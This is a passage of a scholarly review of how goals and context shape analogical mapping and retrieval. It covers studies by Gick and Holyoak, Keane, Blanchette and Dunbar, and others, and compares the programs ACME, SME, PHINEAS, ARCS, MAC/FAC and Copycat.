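The program next copies the explanation to the styrofoam cup and tries to justify it there. Most of it applies unchanged. But the cup isn't ceramic and has no handle, so the program looks for other features that meet the same requirements, and finds that styrofoam insulates and the conical shape gives a grip. The cup is therefore analogous to the mug for this purpose. If the purpose were ornament, the explanation and the relevant features would be different. Two years later, Kedar-Cabelli's *Formulating Concepts According to Purpose* described a working system that derived two different definitions of a cup from the purposes of ornament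 and satisfying thirst.

Kedar-Cabelli's method explains where relevance comes from, at least for objects that people use. Purpose plays its main role before the mapping, because the program uses it to build the explanation that it then maps. Although Kedar-Cabelli offers the method as a correction to Gentner's theory, it fits that theory's separation of purpose from mapping better than ACME does.

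The 1985 version was an initial design, only partly implemented, and someone had to supply the single purpose and all the rules. Without the rule that things with handles are graspable, the program could not have explained the mug. Kedar-Cabelli acknowledges that such rules are only roughly true and that no set of them will be complete.

Her second example shows how much the result can depend on how the purpose is stated. A law prohibits vehicles in a public park, and a policeman catches an 18-year-old speeding through the park on a bicycle. The prosecutor compares the bicycle with a passenger car, which the law clearly prohibits. Kedar-Cabelli takes the law's purpose to be keeping out vehicles that interfere with people's use of the park. A car does this by making noise, polluting the air and crushing the grass. The bicycle flattened the grass and flowers and sped past people, so it is analogous.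 But a defence lawyer could say that the law was meant to keep out motor traffic, and the same method would then find the bicycle's similarity to a car irrelevant. The program can work out what follows from either purpose, but the lawyers disagree about which purpose the law has.

### Matching things that do the same job

Brian Falkenhainer, who helped write SME, used it in PHINEAS, a program that explains physical events by analogy. He found SME's rules about identical relations and one-to-one mapping too strict for solving complex problems. *Analogical Interpretation in Context* (Falkenhainer, 1990) proposes *contextual structure-mapping*, which relaxes these rules when two things play corresponding roles in their own situations.

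A statement's role is whatever else in the description depends on it. High rainfall, for example, helps a crop grow by keeping the land well watered. Irrigation also keeps land well watered, so it can correspond to rainfall in an analogy between two farming regions. If rainfall mattered because it washed the plants' leaves, irrigation could not correspond to it.

Matching by general similarity can go wrong. Suppose the styrofoam cup is now the source and the target is a tin cup with a handle. A program that looks for similar concepts might pair styrofoam with tin, because both are materials. But styrofoam matters because it protects the drinker's hand from the heat, and in the tin cup the handle does this. The handle also gives the drinker something to grip, as the conical shape does in the styrofoam cup. Falkenhainer's program therefore matches both the styrofoam and the conical shape with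 the handle.

It allows such a match only when one thing in one case fills several roles that different things fill in the other; otherwise, one-to-one mapping still applies. If receiving economic aid and giving military aid count as separate roles, this rule would let Barebrute correspond to both Hungerall and Millpower. The rule gives less support to matching Kuwait with Austria, Czechoslovakia and Poland, because all three were victims of an invasion and so filled much the same role.

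The program finds roles by alternating between mapping and analysis. *Analogy in Context* (Falkenhainer, 1990) shows this with two thermostats. In the first, a coil expands as it warms and tilts a tube of mercury, which breaks an electrical connection and closes a gas valve. In the second, a metal rod lengthens as it warms and blocks the gas directly. The second thermostat also has a spring, which only steadies the dial.

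At first the program matches the furnaces, the gas supplies and the pipes, and pairs the valve with the rod, which leaves the coil without a partner. The program then retrieves from its background knowledge that the coil senses temperature. It searches the second device for something that could do this, finds the rod, and adds this information to both descriptions. When it repeats the mapping, the rod corresponds to both the coil and the valve. A match based on what the parts are would have paired the coil with the spring. The first furnace also has a pilot light with no counterpart in the second description, so the program infers that the second furnace has one too.

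Goals influence what goes into the descriptions, and gaps in the current explanation determine what the program looks up next. If several mappings are possible, the program considers only those that offer a needed inference, and uses systematicity to help choose among them. When there is no problem to solve, systematicity decides alone. Because PHINEAS is meant to explain how things behave, it also gives extra weight to matches between behaviours, such as two quantities that are both decreasing. So although PHINEAS grew out of Gentner's theory, it uses purpose both as a strict filter on mappings and, like ACME, as a pressure that favours some matches over others.

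Falkenhainer's cycle also blurs the line between representation and mapping, because it changes the descriptions partway through. A goal that changes the second description of a thermostat acts after the first mapping but before the second. The dispute over whether purpose acts "before" or "during" mapping assumes that people form their descriptions once and then match them, but someone puzzling over an unfamiliar thermostat may well go back and forth between describing and matching.

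The method depends on knowing why each fact matters. A program might have a rule that coffee grows in sunny, mountainous regions with fertile soil and high rainfall, but no information about why the rainfall matters. It then has no grounds for accepting irrigation instead. Even a known reason may be incomplete. If coffee also needs the humid air that comes with rain, the crop may fail in the irrigated region, and nothing in the analogy will have indicated that risk. Falkenhainer regards learning what is relevant as a fundamental problem that his account does not solve.

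### Will the inference work in the new case?

People may need to adapt an inference before they can use it, even when it answers the right question. Novick and Holyoak (1991) gave college students mathematical word problems to solve by analogy with a problem whose solution they had studied. Students who matched the two problems correctly still had to adapt the old procedure to the new problem, and this was a major source of difficulty.

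The cognitive scientist Mark Keane asked whether people consider ease of adaptation when they choose between mappings. His 1994 experiment used the psychologist Norman Maier's two-string problem, in which a person must tie together two strings that hang from a ceiling, too far apart to hold one and reach the other. Before seeing the problem, 63 computer science students in Dublin memorised a story about people escaping from a burning tower by helicopter. In every version, one rescue plan failed and another succeeded.

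In the successful plan, the people used a stick to reach a winch hanging from the helicopter. In half of the versions, the failed plan was to tie themselves to the winch and swing to the next building. In the others, it was to catch the winch with a lasso. Each plan suggests a way to bring the strings together. Swinging one of the strings is easiest to adapt, because it needs only what is already in the room. The stick would have to come from somewhere else, but it should work better than a floppy lasso. The students' ratings followed the same order, at 5.4 out of 7 for swinging, 4.46 for the stick and 2.71 for the lasso.

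Keane asked students what answer the story suggested, whether or not they thought it was good. He left out four students who had remembered the story badly, and 48 of the other 59 used one of the two plans in their story.

| Plans in the story | Used the stick, which succeeded | Used the other plan, which failed |
|---|---|---|
| Stick and swing | 8 | 17 |
| Stick and lasso | 20 | 3 |

Keane's *On Adaptation in Analogy* (1996) reports two experiments. The first varied both whether a plan had succeeded and how adaptable it was. Students used the more adaptable plan 37 times and the less adaptable one 11 times. They used the successful plan 28 times and the failed one 20 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The second experiment varied only the plans' relative adaptability. Keane concludes that adaptability clearly affects which plan people choose, but that there is little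 evidence that success does.

Keane calls success a "pragmatic" factor because a person might reason that what worked before will work again. This idea is much narrower than Holyoak and Thagard's. It concerns whether the characters in the story succeeded, while every student had the same processing goal, to solve the problem with the strings. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether changing that goal would change the mapping. Holyoak and Thagard could even cite the effect of adaptability as support, since a plan that is easier to carry out serves the student's purpose better.

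The 1994 test of success was also weak. The stick plan always succeeded, so no version had swinging succeed and the stick fail. We can tell that success didn't outweigh everything else, but not whether it made some difference. Keane also didn't compare these students with others who had read no story. People sometimes think of swinging a string on their own, so some of the 17 may have got the idea from the problem rather than the story.

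Adaptability might also take effect after the mapping. A student could have worked out both plans and written down the better one, despite the instruction to ignore how good it was. About 80 per cent of the students gave only one solution, but they may have considered others.

Judging adaptability takes more than checking for missing objects. Swinging and lassoing both use string that is already in the room, so such a check would rate them equally, yet the students rated them very differently. Keane thinks it more plausible that people imagine carrying out each plan. PHINEAS tests its physical explanations in a similar way. After explaining the evaporation of alcohol by analogy with salt dissolving in water, it simulates the proposed process and compares the predictions with the observations.

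## How goals affect which past cases come to mind

Keane asked his students what the helicopter story suggested, so they knew which source to use. Spellman and Holyoak's students had both cases on paper. Outside the laboratory, people often have only the target and must recall a source before their goals can affect the mapping.

### The general and the tumour

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, studied retrieval with a problem devised by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. Strong rays would destroy the tumour, but also the healthy tissue in their path. Weak rays would harm neither the tumour nor the tissue. The task is to work out how the doctor can destroy the tumour and spare the healthy tissue.

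One solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once, so that they are strong only where they meet. Some students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Roads lead out from the fortress in all directions, with mines that only a large force would set off. The general divides his army into small groups, which take different roads and reach the fortress at the same time.

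When students had the story in front of them and were told to use it, 76 per cent proposed using several rays, compared with 8 per cent of students without the story. In a later experiment, 27 students memorised the general's story and two irrelevant ones for what seemed to be a memory test, then tried the radiation problem. The researchers told 12 of them that one of the stories might help, and 11 of these found the solution. Only 3 of the other 15 did, and 2 of those 3 said they had not considered using the stories. Both groups remembered the general's story equally well.

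According to Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), people have to both notice the analogy and apply it to benefit from the story before the hint, but after the hint they only have to apply it. Summarising this research, Pedone (2001) gives a success rate of about 10 per cent without a story and 30 per cent with a story but no hint. A hint adds about another 50 percentage points.

These figures give a rough estimate of how many people notice the analogy. Let *c* be the share who would solve the problem without a story. Of the rest, let *a* be the share who can apply the story and *n* the share who notice it unprompted. If noticing and applying are independent, *c* + (1 − *c*)*na* solve the problem before the hint and *c* + (1 − *c*)*a* have solved it by the end, so

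*n* = (before − *c*) / (by the end − *c*) = (.30 − .10) / (.80 − .10) ≈ .29.

So fewer than a third of the people who could have used the story thought of it on their own. They all wanted to solve the problem, and the general's goal was much like the doctor's, but neither reliably brought the story to mind.

Gick and Holyoak suggest that students missed the analogy partly because they had read the story for a memory test. Such a test draws attention to the exact wording, so people may store a description too detailed to have much in common with a medical problem.

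They also tested whether people notice a useful story more easily if they are already stuck on the problem, and found no sign that they do. Of the 20 students who worked on the problem for ten minutes before reading the story, 35 per cent solved it after the story but before the hint, compared with 41 per cent of the 17 who read the story first.

Christensen and Schunn (2005) found that people working on insight problems spontaneously used analogous cues that they met after failing to solve a problem. This doesn't contradict the earlier result. Christensen and Schunn compared a useful cue with a distracting task, and Gick and Holyoak's students also did better after the general's story than after an irrelevant one. Neither comparison shows that people notice a cue more easily after failing to solve a problem than before attempting it.

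### Remembering what looks alike

The past cases people recall often resemble the new case on the surface. *MAC/FAC* (Forbus, Gentner and Law, 1994) describes an experiment in which participants read 32 stories. In one, a hawk called Karla offers her feathers to a hunter, who promises not to attack her. About a week later, the participants read 20 new stories and wrote down any old ones that came to mind. Each new story had the same main events as an old one, but only some also had the same causal structure or similar characters and objects.

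| Shared with the old story, besides the events | Share of old stories recalled |
|---|---|
| Characters and objects, causal structure | 56% |
| Characters and objects only | 53% |
| Causal structure only | 12% |
| Neither | 9% |

The order was very different when participants judged how well inferences would carry over from one story to the other. They gave high ratings to pairs with the same causal structure and low ratings to pairs with only similar characters and objects. People who judged the pairs immediately after the recall task rated the matches that had come to mind most easily as unsound.

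Surface resemblance can be useful, as when someone riding an unfamiliar bicycle remembers other bicycles. These participants had no problem to solve, so the experiment doesn't show what a person looking for a solution would recall.

In *Competition in Analogical Transfer*, Francis and Wickens (1996) gave people the radiation problem and two stories that could help. One story, about using ultrasound on a lightbulb, suggested aiming several weak rays at the tumour. The other, about a general who uses an open supply route, suggested sending strong rays through an open passage such as the oesophagus.

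Some students read one of these stories and an irrelevant one. Without a hint, 77 per cent of those who read the lightbulb story proposed several rays, and 59 per cent of those who read the general's story proposed an open passage. Of the 34 students who read both useful stories, 68 per cent proposed several rays and only 9 per cent an open passage. But when the researchers later told these students to use the general's story, 68 per cent could derive the open-passage solution from it, so the difficulty was mainly in retrieving the story, not in mapping it.

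Both stories offered a way to achieve the doctor's goal, so the goal can't explain why students drew almost entirely on one of them. In a second experiment, the researchers swapped the solutions between the two settings. Students who read both stories now preferred the open passage, by 65 per cent to 24. This suggests that the lightbulb story was easier to recall, but the result is hard to interpret because 41 per cent of students who had read no story about an open passage also thought of using one.

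### When people recall by plans and goals

Colleen Seifert and colleagues reported in 1986 that stories with the same theme can become linked in memory. A theme here is a pattern of plans and goals, such as taking a precaution only after the damage is done. The researchers looked for priming, which occurs when reading about one story makes people respond faster to a sentence from another. According to Forbus and colleagues, priming occurred if people had first studied a list of themes and judged how similar pairs of stories were in theme, but not if they had only read the stories.

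In a study reported in 1988, Jeremy Faries and Brian Reiser gave new problems to people who had learned the programming language LISP in a series of intensive sessions. Each new problem looked like one earlier problem but had the structure of another. The learners were able to recall the problem with the same structure despite the distracting resemblance. Programmers have good reason to remember what a piece of code achieves, so the learners' goals plausibly guided their recall. But the training may also have taught them to describe programs in more useful terms, whatever their goal at the time.

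What people do with a source when they first encounter it affects what they recall later. Robert Schumacher and Gentner found that people who wrote out the meaning of each proverb on a list later recalled more structurally similar proverbs than people who only read them or rated their cleverness.

A goal given later may have less effect. In another experiment, Schumacher and Gentner gave people a list of proverbs to read, followed by new proverbs that resembled earlier ones either in structure or on the surface. One group wrote down any earlier proverb that came to mind, and recalled about twice as many surface matches as analogies. The other group was told to write down only structural matches, and as many as possible. They reported far fewer surface matches than the first group, but no more analogies. The instruction seems to have helped them reject unsuitable proverbs after recalling them,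 but not recall better ones.

This is some of the most direct evidence on the effect of changing a goal at the time of recall, but the goal was unusual because "find something with the same structure" gives a person nothing specific to search for. A sugar planter who wants to know whether a crop will grow, by contrast, can search for places with similar soil and rain. The experiment shows that people can't recall more analogies just by deciding to, but it leaves open whether a more specific goal would help.

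Trying to explain something may affect which past cases come to mind. Forbus and colleagues cite a 1991 study by Stephen Read and Ian Cesa in which people who had to explain a scenario were reminded of analogous cases relatively often. Looking for an explanation requires thinking about causes, which could then serve as cues for recalling other cases.

### Sources for an argument

People making a political argument often need a source for an analogy but don't need any particular one. Blanchette and Dunbar (1998), in *Constraints on the production and evaluation of analogies*, studied how people produce their own analogies. In their work on the Canadian debate about eliminating the government's deficit, participants imagined that a campaign for or against the policy had hired them as consultants. They had 20 minutes to come up with analogies for the campaign to use.

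In 2000 Blanchette and Dunbar published three experiments comparing this sort of task with the usual laboratory one. When people produced their own sources, most of the analogies had little surface similarity to the target, and most relied on complex shared structure. But when people had to retrieve sources the researchers had given them, surface similarity largely determined what they recalled. Blanchette and Dunbar concluded that earlier research had underestimated people's ability to use structure.

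The aim changed between the experiments from arguing for a position to recalling a past case, but people's freedom to choose a source also changed. Critics pointed out that people might be making up analogies during the task. For example, a campaigner who compares cutting the deficit to pulling out a rotten tooth may not be remembering any particular visit to the dentist. Such an analogy is weak evidence of which past cases the goal brought to mind.

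A high share of distant analogies among the sources people produce is also compatible with strong surface effects in recall, because people may know many more distant cases than close ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person knows 10 usable close cases, which resemble the target on the surface and in structure, and 100 distant ones, which share only its structure. If each case comes to mind as often as in the experiment with Karla's story, we would expect the person to recall 10 × .56 = 5.6 close cases and 100 × .12 = 12 distant ones. About two-thirds of the person's analogies would then be distant, even though each close case was more than four times as likely to come to mind.

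Máximo Trench and Ricardo Minervino avoided both problems in 2015 by using popular films that their participants had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. Participants had to persuade someone with an analogy, in a scenario that had the same structure as events in one of the films. When the scenario also resembled the film on the surface, 70 per cent retrieved the film and used it, compared with only 30 per cent when it did not. Surface resemblance therefore still matters when people want to persuade and have encountered the source in ordinary life.

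The 30 per cent for distant films is well above the 12 per cent for distant stories about Karla and others. The persuasive goal may explain the difference, or people may remember a popular film better than one of 32 short stories. To isolate the effect of the goal, researchers would have to give two groups the same films and scenarios, then ask one group to persuade and the other to do something else, such as explain what was happening.

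Persuasion also changes what counts as a good source. A forecaster who wants to know what will happen in Nicaragua needs a case whose outcome is informative, even if few people have heard of it. But a speaker who has already chosen the conclusion needs a case that the audience will recognise and judge the way he wants. The speaker who wanted money for the Contras could start from people his audience admired, such as the Hungarians of 1956, and look for something they had in common with the Contras. An opponent would start from people the audience despised. If the audience knew nothing about Hungary, the first speaker would need another source, even though the comparison would be structurally just as good.

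This describes how a speaker could choose among sources, and perhaps how he would search for them. The films experiment shows only that surface resemblance affects the search. It did not vary the audience or the conclusion people had to argue for.

### ARCS: a label for what matters

ARCS, which stands for Analog Retrieval by Constraint Satisfaction, is the companion program to ACME. Thagard, Holyoak, Greg Nelson and David Gochfeld published it in 1990. The user gives it a description of the new case, called the *probe*, and a memory of stored cases. It then works as follows:

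1. It selects every stored case that has at least one predicate similar in meaning to a predicate in the probe. It judges similarity with the help of WordNet, a database of relations between words.
2. It builds a network of possible correspondences like ACME's, with inhibitory links between the stored cases so that they compete.
3. It links a special pragmatic unit to every predicate that the user has marked as important.
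4. It runs the network until the activations settle. The stored cases with the highest activations are the best candidates for retrieval.

In Aaron's case, the user could mark "hurt" as important. This would give extra support to memories of earlier injuries without changing the description of the morning. ARCS therefore handles purpose in retrieval the same way ACME handles it in mapping. Both are limited because the user must already know which facts matter.

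The first step also selects far too many cases. Nearly every story contains a predicate such as "cause", so if ARCS counted it, almost all the stored cases would enter the network. To keep the computation manageable, ARCS ignores "cause", "if" and similar predicates when it selects cases. Forbus and colleagues find this paradoxical in a program that gives purpose a central role, since these are the relations that make a case useful for drawing inferences.

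### MAC/FAC: a goal as part of the description

The rival program, MAC/FAC, takes its name from "many are called but few are chosen". Its first stage, MAC, ignores structure and just counts how often each predicate occurs in a description. The resulting list of counts is called a *content vector*. If *p*ᵢ is the number of times that predicate *i* occurs in the probe and *m*ᵢ the number of times it occurs in a stored case, the score for that case is

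score = Σ*p*ᵢ*m*ᵢ / (√Σ*p*ᵢ² × √Σ*m*ᵢ²).

The score is 1 if the two descriptions use the same predicates in the same proportions, and 0 if they share none. MAC sends the highest-scoring case, and any others that score within 10 per cent of it, to the second stage, FAC. There, the Structure-Mapping Engine compares each case with the probe, and FAC retrieves the best structural match and any others within 10 per cent of it.

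In MAC/FAC, Forbus and colleagues assume that a person's goal is already part of the probe and affects retrieval like any other part, rather than through a pragmatic unit. A small invented version of Aaron's morning shows how this could work. He has two memories, one of being dressed and one of his mother kissing a bump better. His goal of relieving her pain adds "relieve" and a second mention of "hurt" to the probe, since the hurt is what he wants to relieve.

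| Predicate | Probe without goal | Probe with goal | Memory of dressing | Memory of bump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mother | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| dress | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| hurt | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| kiss | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| relieve | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Without the goal, the memory of dressing scores .82 and the memory of the bump scores .65. The bump's score is more than 10 per cent below the best score, so that memory isn't passed to FAC. With the goal, the scores are .53 and .86, and only the memory of the bump is passed to FAC. Aaron's goal therefore determines which case he recalls, although the program doesn't treat it as a goal.

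Forbus and colleagues argue that what people retrieve should depend on the rest of the situation as well as the goal. For example, a hungry person will think of different ways to get food in a restaurant, a supermarket and a forest. They also object to retrieval programs that require the old and new cases to have the same goal, since people can recall something useful that they learned while pursuing a different goal.

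But the example works only because the probe and the memory both contain "relieve". If the memory had used "soothe", MAC would have found no match for that predicate, and the bump's score would have fallen to .71. The bump would still have scored highest here, but in a large memory such differences could easily keep a useful case from being retrieved. ARCS can use WordNet to connect the two words. Forbus and colleagues reply that people can search again with a revised description, and that in a large memory recalling too many irrelevant cases is the greater danger.

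In their account of the proverbs experiment, people can't control MAC, so the instruction to look for analogies didn't bring more of them to mind, but people can adjust what FAC accepts and so reject surface matches. A goal could also affect the second stage through the pragmatic marking that Forbus and Oblinger added to SME. Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues (2017) described *match filters*, which let a larger program pass the constraints of its task to SME. With these filters, a goal can affect the mapping as well as the description that starts the search.

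### The published comparison

Forbus, Gentner and Law, who designed MAC/FAC, made the main comparison of the two programs. They ran both on 100 of Aesop's fables, 25 Shakespeare plays and several sets of test stories, all prepared by ARCS's designers. Thagard had given them the ARCS program and its databases.

| Probe | Stored cases | ARCS | MAC/FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story analogous to "Sour Grapes" | Fables | "Sour Grapes" | "Sour Grapes" |
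| Story analogous to "Sour Grapes" | Fables and plays | *The Taming of the Shrew* first, "Sour Grapes" far down the list | "Sour Grapes" |
| *West Side Story* | Plays | *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, just ahead of *Romeo and Juliet* | *Romeo and Juliet* |

MAC/FAC was also typically about a hundred times faster than ARCS. With the hawk stories, ARCS activated a story that shared only its events with the probe more strongly than one that also had similar characters, whereas people recalled the one with similar characters more often. MAC/FAC matched the human order when tested on its designers' own version of these stories.

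However, MAC/FAC reproduced only the order of the human results. When the probe shared only events and causal structure with a stored story, MAC/FAC retrieved that story 67 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for people. A higher rate isn't surprising, because the program had only 18 stories to search and, unlike people, didn't have a week to forget them. But it doesn't yet explain why people miss so many analogies.

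Forbus and colleagues also had to decide which of ARCS's results counted as retrieved, because its designers had never specified a cut-off. They followed the lists in the original article where they could. When they removed WordNet and let ARCS match only identical predicates, it no longer ranked plays above "Sour Grapes", and it ranked *Romeo and Juliet* first for *West Side Story*. Much of its trouble therefore came from matching loosely similar words, though it still did badly with the hawk stories even after this change.

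The comparison's main limitation for the dispute about purpose is that it did not test the effects of goals. Forbus and colleagues said that researchers could best study those effects by building each program into a larger one with a task to perform. ARCS's poor results therefore count against its treatment of similarity, but not against its pragmatic unit. A fair test of that unit would give both programs the same memory and different goals, then compare what they retrieved with what people recalled under each goal.

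MAC/FAC also lacks any competition between stored cases, which ARCS builds into its network. Charles Wharton and colleagues found that shared structure affects recall more when several memories compete, and ARCS can reproduce this. Both programs predict that the better match has an advantage when two stories could help with the same problem, but Francis and Wickens doubt that either can easily explain a preference as large as 68 per cent to 9 per cent.

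## How context changes the description of the things compared

ARCS and MAC/FAC search through cases that somebody has already described, and ACME and SME match such descriptions. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), in *High-Level Perception, Representation, and Analogy*, argue that programs like these start too late. A real situation contains far more information than any one analogy needs, and a programmer who reduces it to a few dozen statements has already done most of the work of deciding what is relevant.

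### Descriptions prepared in advance

Chalmers and colleagues use DNA to explain the problem. They say we probably have a single rich description of DNA in long-term memory, but different analogies use very different parts of it. Comparing DNA with a zipper requires thinking of two strands that join along their length and can separate, while comparing it with a computer program requires thinking of the order of the bases and how a cell reads them. A programmer who knows which comparison is coming can write down only the relevant facts.

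They suspect that this happened with SME. They say that in every published example, the descriptions were just right for the analogy the program then found.

Chalmers and colleagues make the same complaint about BACON, a program that rediscovered Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the sun to the time it takes to orbit. Morrison and Dietrich (1995) explain in *Structure-Mapping vs. High-level Perception* that BACON received exactly the data it needed, and that a beginning physics student could have derived the law from them. Kepler had to work out which data mattered. Chalmers and colleagues call BACON's advantage "20-20 hindsight".

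Chalmers and colleagues argue that SME cannot be defended, even in principle, by supposing that another module will eventually supply the descriptions. If the right description of DNA depends on what we are comparing it with, a module that finished its work before the comparison began would have no basis for choosing that description.

Gentner's side has evidence that how people describe a thing depends on what they compare it with. Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998), in *Analogy just looks like high level perception*, describe an experiment that Douglas Medin, Robert Goldstone and Gentner published in 1993. People saw a drawing of a creature whose hand had four bumps, one a different size from the others. When they compared it with another creature and listed what the two had in common, they said that both had three prongs if the other creature had three, and four if it had four.

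A single description written beforehand could not have led to both answers, unless it mentioned only "bumps" and the counting came later. So the experiment supports the claim by Chalmers and colleagues that the comparison influences how things are described. It doesn't show their more ambitious claim that describing and comparing are one process.

### How Copycat builds its descriptions

Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell designed Copycat to build descriptions and match them at the same time. In a typical problem, abc changes to abd, and the program has to change ijk in the same way. The program starts with only the identity of each letter, which letters are adjacent, and which are at the ends of each string. It has to work out that abc is in alphabetical order and whether that matters.

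It stores its knowledge of the alphabet in the *Slipnet*, a network of concepts such as "first", "last", "successor" and "group". Mitchell and Hofstadter, in *The Role of Computational Temperature in a Computer Model of Concepts*, explain that a link in this network represents both a relationship between two concepts and the possibility of replacing one with the other. They call such a replacement a *slippage*. For example, letting "letter" slip to "group of letters" helps match abc with iijjkk, because the pair kk can then correspond to c.

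How easily concepts slip depends on what the program has found so far. Each concept has an activation, which rises when the program finds an instance of it, spreads to neighbouring concepts and decays if nothing keeps it up. The labels on the links between concepts are concepts too. For instance, "opposite" labels the links between "first" and "last" and between "left" and "right". If "opposite" becomes active, the program treats the concepts in each pair as more similar and can more easily replace either with the other.

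Small pieces of code called *codelets* build the description. One codelet might find that b comes after a in the alphabet, another might estimate how useful this relation is, and a third might add it to the description. Each waiting codelet has an urgency, and the program chooses the next one to run at random, with a bias towards more urgent ones. Some codelets look for any structure, while others look for instances of a concept that is already active. Finding one successor relation therefore makes the program more likely to find others.

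A number called the *temperature* controls how random these choices are. It starts at 100, when the program has built nothing, and falls as the program builds good structures. If one way of grouping the letters looks much stronger than another, the program still has a reasonable chance of choosing the weaker one at a high temperature, but almost no chance at a low one. This lets the program try many descriptions briefly while it has built little, and then settle on one.

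### What does xyz become?

The obvious answer for ijk is ijl, because we replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. The same rule fails for xyz, since z has no successor. Many people answer xya, but Mitchell and Hofstadter don't allow the alphabet to start again at a, because they want the program to look at the problem differently. In the run that they describe, it did so as follows:

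1. Codelets find relations between neighbouring letters, and match c with z because both are at the right-hand end. The temperature falls from 100 to 76.
2. "Successor" is now active, so more codelets look for successors and find them in xyz. The program describes both strings as running forwards through the alphabet, and matches a with x, b with y and c with z.
3. It describes the change to abd as "replace the rightmost letter by its successor". The temperature is almost zero by now, but the program can't apply the rule to z.
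4. This failure sends the temperature back to 100, and codelets start breaking up the old structures. Because z caused the failure, the concept of z becomes highly active. Activation spreads from it to "last in the alphabet", and from there to "first in the alphabet".
5. A codelet matches a with z, as the first and last letters of the alphabet. This match also pairs the left-hand end of abc with the right-hand end of xyz.
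6. Under pressure from this match, the program redescribes xyz as running backwards from right to left: z, y, x. The temperature falls to 60 and then much lower.
7. "Rightmost" slips to "leftmost" and "successor" to "predecessor", so the rule becomes "replace the leftmost letter by its predecessor". The x becomes w, and the answer is wyz.

The matching in step 5 changes the description in step 6, and the new description then supports the rest of the matching. This solution would have been much harder to find if a programmer had fixed the description of xyz as three letters in alphabetical order from left to right.

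But the run was unusual. Mitchell and Hofstadter say the program rarely answered wyz at that stage of its development, and more often gave xyd, yyz or xyz itself. According to Burns and Holyoak, wyz had become the program's second most common answer by 1993, after xyd. People who weren't allowed to answer xya gave wyz most often. Copycat shows how a person might arrive at wyz, but doesn't reproduce how often people do.

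### How the surrounding letters change the answer

The change from abc to abd is the same in all of these problems, but the other string affects how we should understand it. Here is one good answer to each:

| String to change | Answer | Description behind the answer |
|---|---|---|
| ijk | ijl | Three letters in alphabetical order |
| iijjkk | iijjll | Three pairs, each in the role of one letter |
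| kji | kjh | Three letters in reverse alphabetical order |
| xyz | wyz | Three letters going backwards from the end of the alphabet |
| mrrjjj | mrrjjjj | Groups of one, two and three letters |

Swapping left and right is a good idea for xyz, but there is no reason to do it for ijk. A fixed list of permitted replacements would either allow the swap in both problems or forbid it in both. In Copycat the swap is always possible, but it becomes likely only when something in the problem makes the concept "opposite" relevant.

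*The Right Concept at the Right Time* (Mitchell and Hofstadter, 1990) uses the last string in the table to show how a concept becomes relevant. Most people change mrrjjj to mrrkkk, treating the three j's as one letter. This answer ignores the alphabetical order of abc, which m, r and j don't share. But the lengths of the groups, 1, 2 and 3, form a sequence just as a, b and c do. Increasing the last length by one gives mrrjjjj.

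In one reported run, the program recorded the length of rr fairly early, after about 225 codelets. This information didn't help at that point, so "length" lost much of its activation. Meanwhile, the groups rr and jjj made the program look for more groups of repeated letters, and it tried treating m as a group of one, a strange description of a single letter that it normally avoids. But a group of one has a very noticeable length, so "length" became active again. The program then found that the lengths formed the sequence 1, 2, 3 and matched it with abc.

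Whether the length of rr matters depends on the neighbouring letters. If the string were mrrrrjj, the program might still record the lengths, but 1, 4 and 2 don't form a sequence like abc, so the concept of length would probably fade again.

Over about 650 runs, Copycat gave nine different answers to the mrrjjj problem, and mrrkkk was the most common. Runs that ended in mrrjjjj had an average final temperature of 14, compared with 40 or more for every other answer. A lower temperature means a better-organised description by the program's own measure, so the best-organised description was not the one it found most often. Mitchell and Hofstadter emphasise that the program hardly ever gave very odd answers, such as drrjjj, although it could have. They don't claim that the frequencies should match people's.

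### A context without a purpose

In all these examples, the context comes from the problem itself. The letters in one string affect how Copycat describes the other letters. A processing goal would come from outside the strings, and Copycat has no way to represent one. Its task is always to change the last string in the same way the first was changed.

Suppose one teacher sets the mrrjjj problem as alphabet practice and another sets it as counting practice. The first might hope for mrrkkk and the second for mrrjjjj. Copycat can give either answer, but which one it gives on a particular run depends on chance, not on the teacher's goal.

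This makes it a possible model of how people differ when they have no special purpose. When Spellman and Holyoak gave students no goal, the students split between two matches for Anthar. Random differences in what each student noticed first could produce such a split, but they could not explain why the preferred match depended on the goal in the later experiment.

A programmer could give Copycat a purpose by activating "length" before the counting teacher's problem begins. This would be much like marking a fact as IMPORTANT in ACME, because a person would still have to work out that counting makes length relevant. Copycat can detect that a concept is relevant to the strings it is given, but not that it is relevant to a person's purpose in using them.

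Even so, Copycat does not fully separate describing from matching, and neither does Falkenhainer's cycle. A goal that activated the concept "length" halfway through a Copycat run would change both the description and the matching.

### Modules that take turns

Forbus and colleagues accept that describing and matching affect each other, but deny that this makes the two processes inseparable. They point out that breathing and blood circulation also depend heavily on each other, yet biologists have learned a great deal by studying the lungs and the heart as separate systems.

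They propose that the two processes alternate. In the drawing experiment, the visual system might at first record only that the creature's hand has some bumps. A first comparison with the three-pronged creature suggests that this one also has three prongs. The viewer looks again, finds three bumps of about the same size and groups them together. A comparison with the four-pronged creature suggests four prongs instead, so the viewer ignores the difference in size. On this account, a creature's shape still limits how it can be described, so nobody would see six prongs on the three-pronged creature, whatever the comparison.

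The drawing experiment did not test this proposal about how people might do the task. But Forbus and colleagues can point to a program that works this way, Falkenhainer's PHINEAS, which alternates between mapping and analysis. In one example, PHINEAS receives a description of how the temperatures change when a hot brick goes into cold water. It has no theory of heat, but it retrieves a case in which liquid flowed until two pressures were equal, and SME matches pressure with temperature.

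PHINEAS then proposes that something flows from the brick to the water, but a flow needs a path, and the description doesn't mention one. The program finds in its background knowledge that an object immersed in a liquid is touching it, and that a path is a kind of connection. It can now treat the contact between the brick and the water as the path. The first mapping therefore led the program to add this contact to the description.

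Forbus and colleagues also point out that Mitchell, one of Copycat's designers, separates the parts of the program that build descriptions from the parts that compare them in her 1993 analysis, and explains how they interact. They argue that if Copycat consists of such parts, it can't be evidence that the two processes are inseparable.

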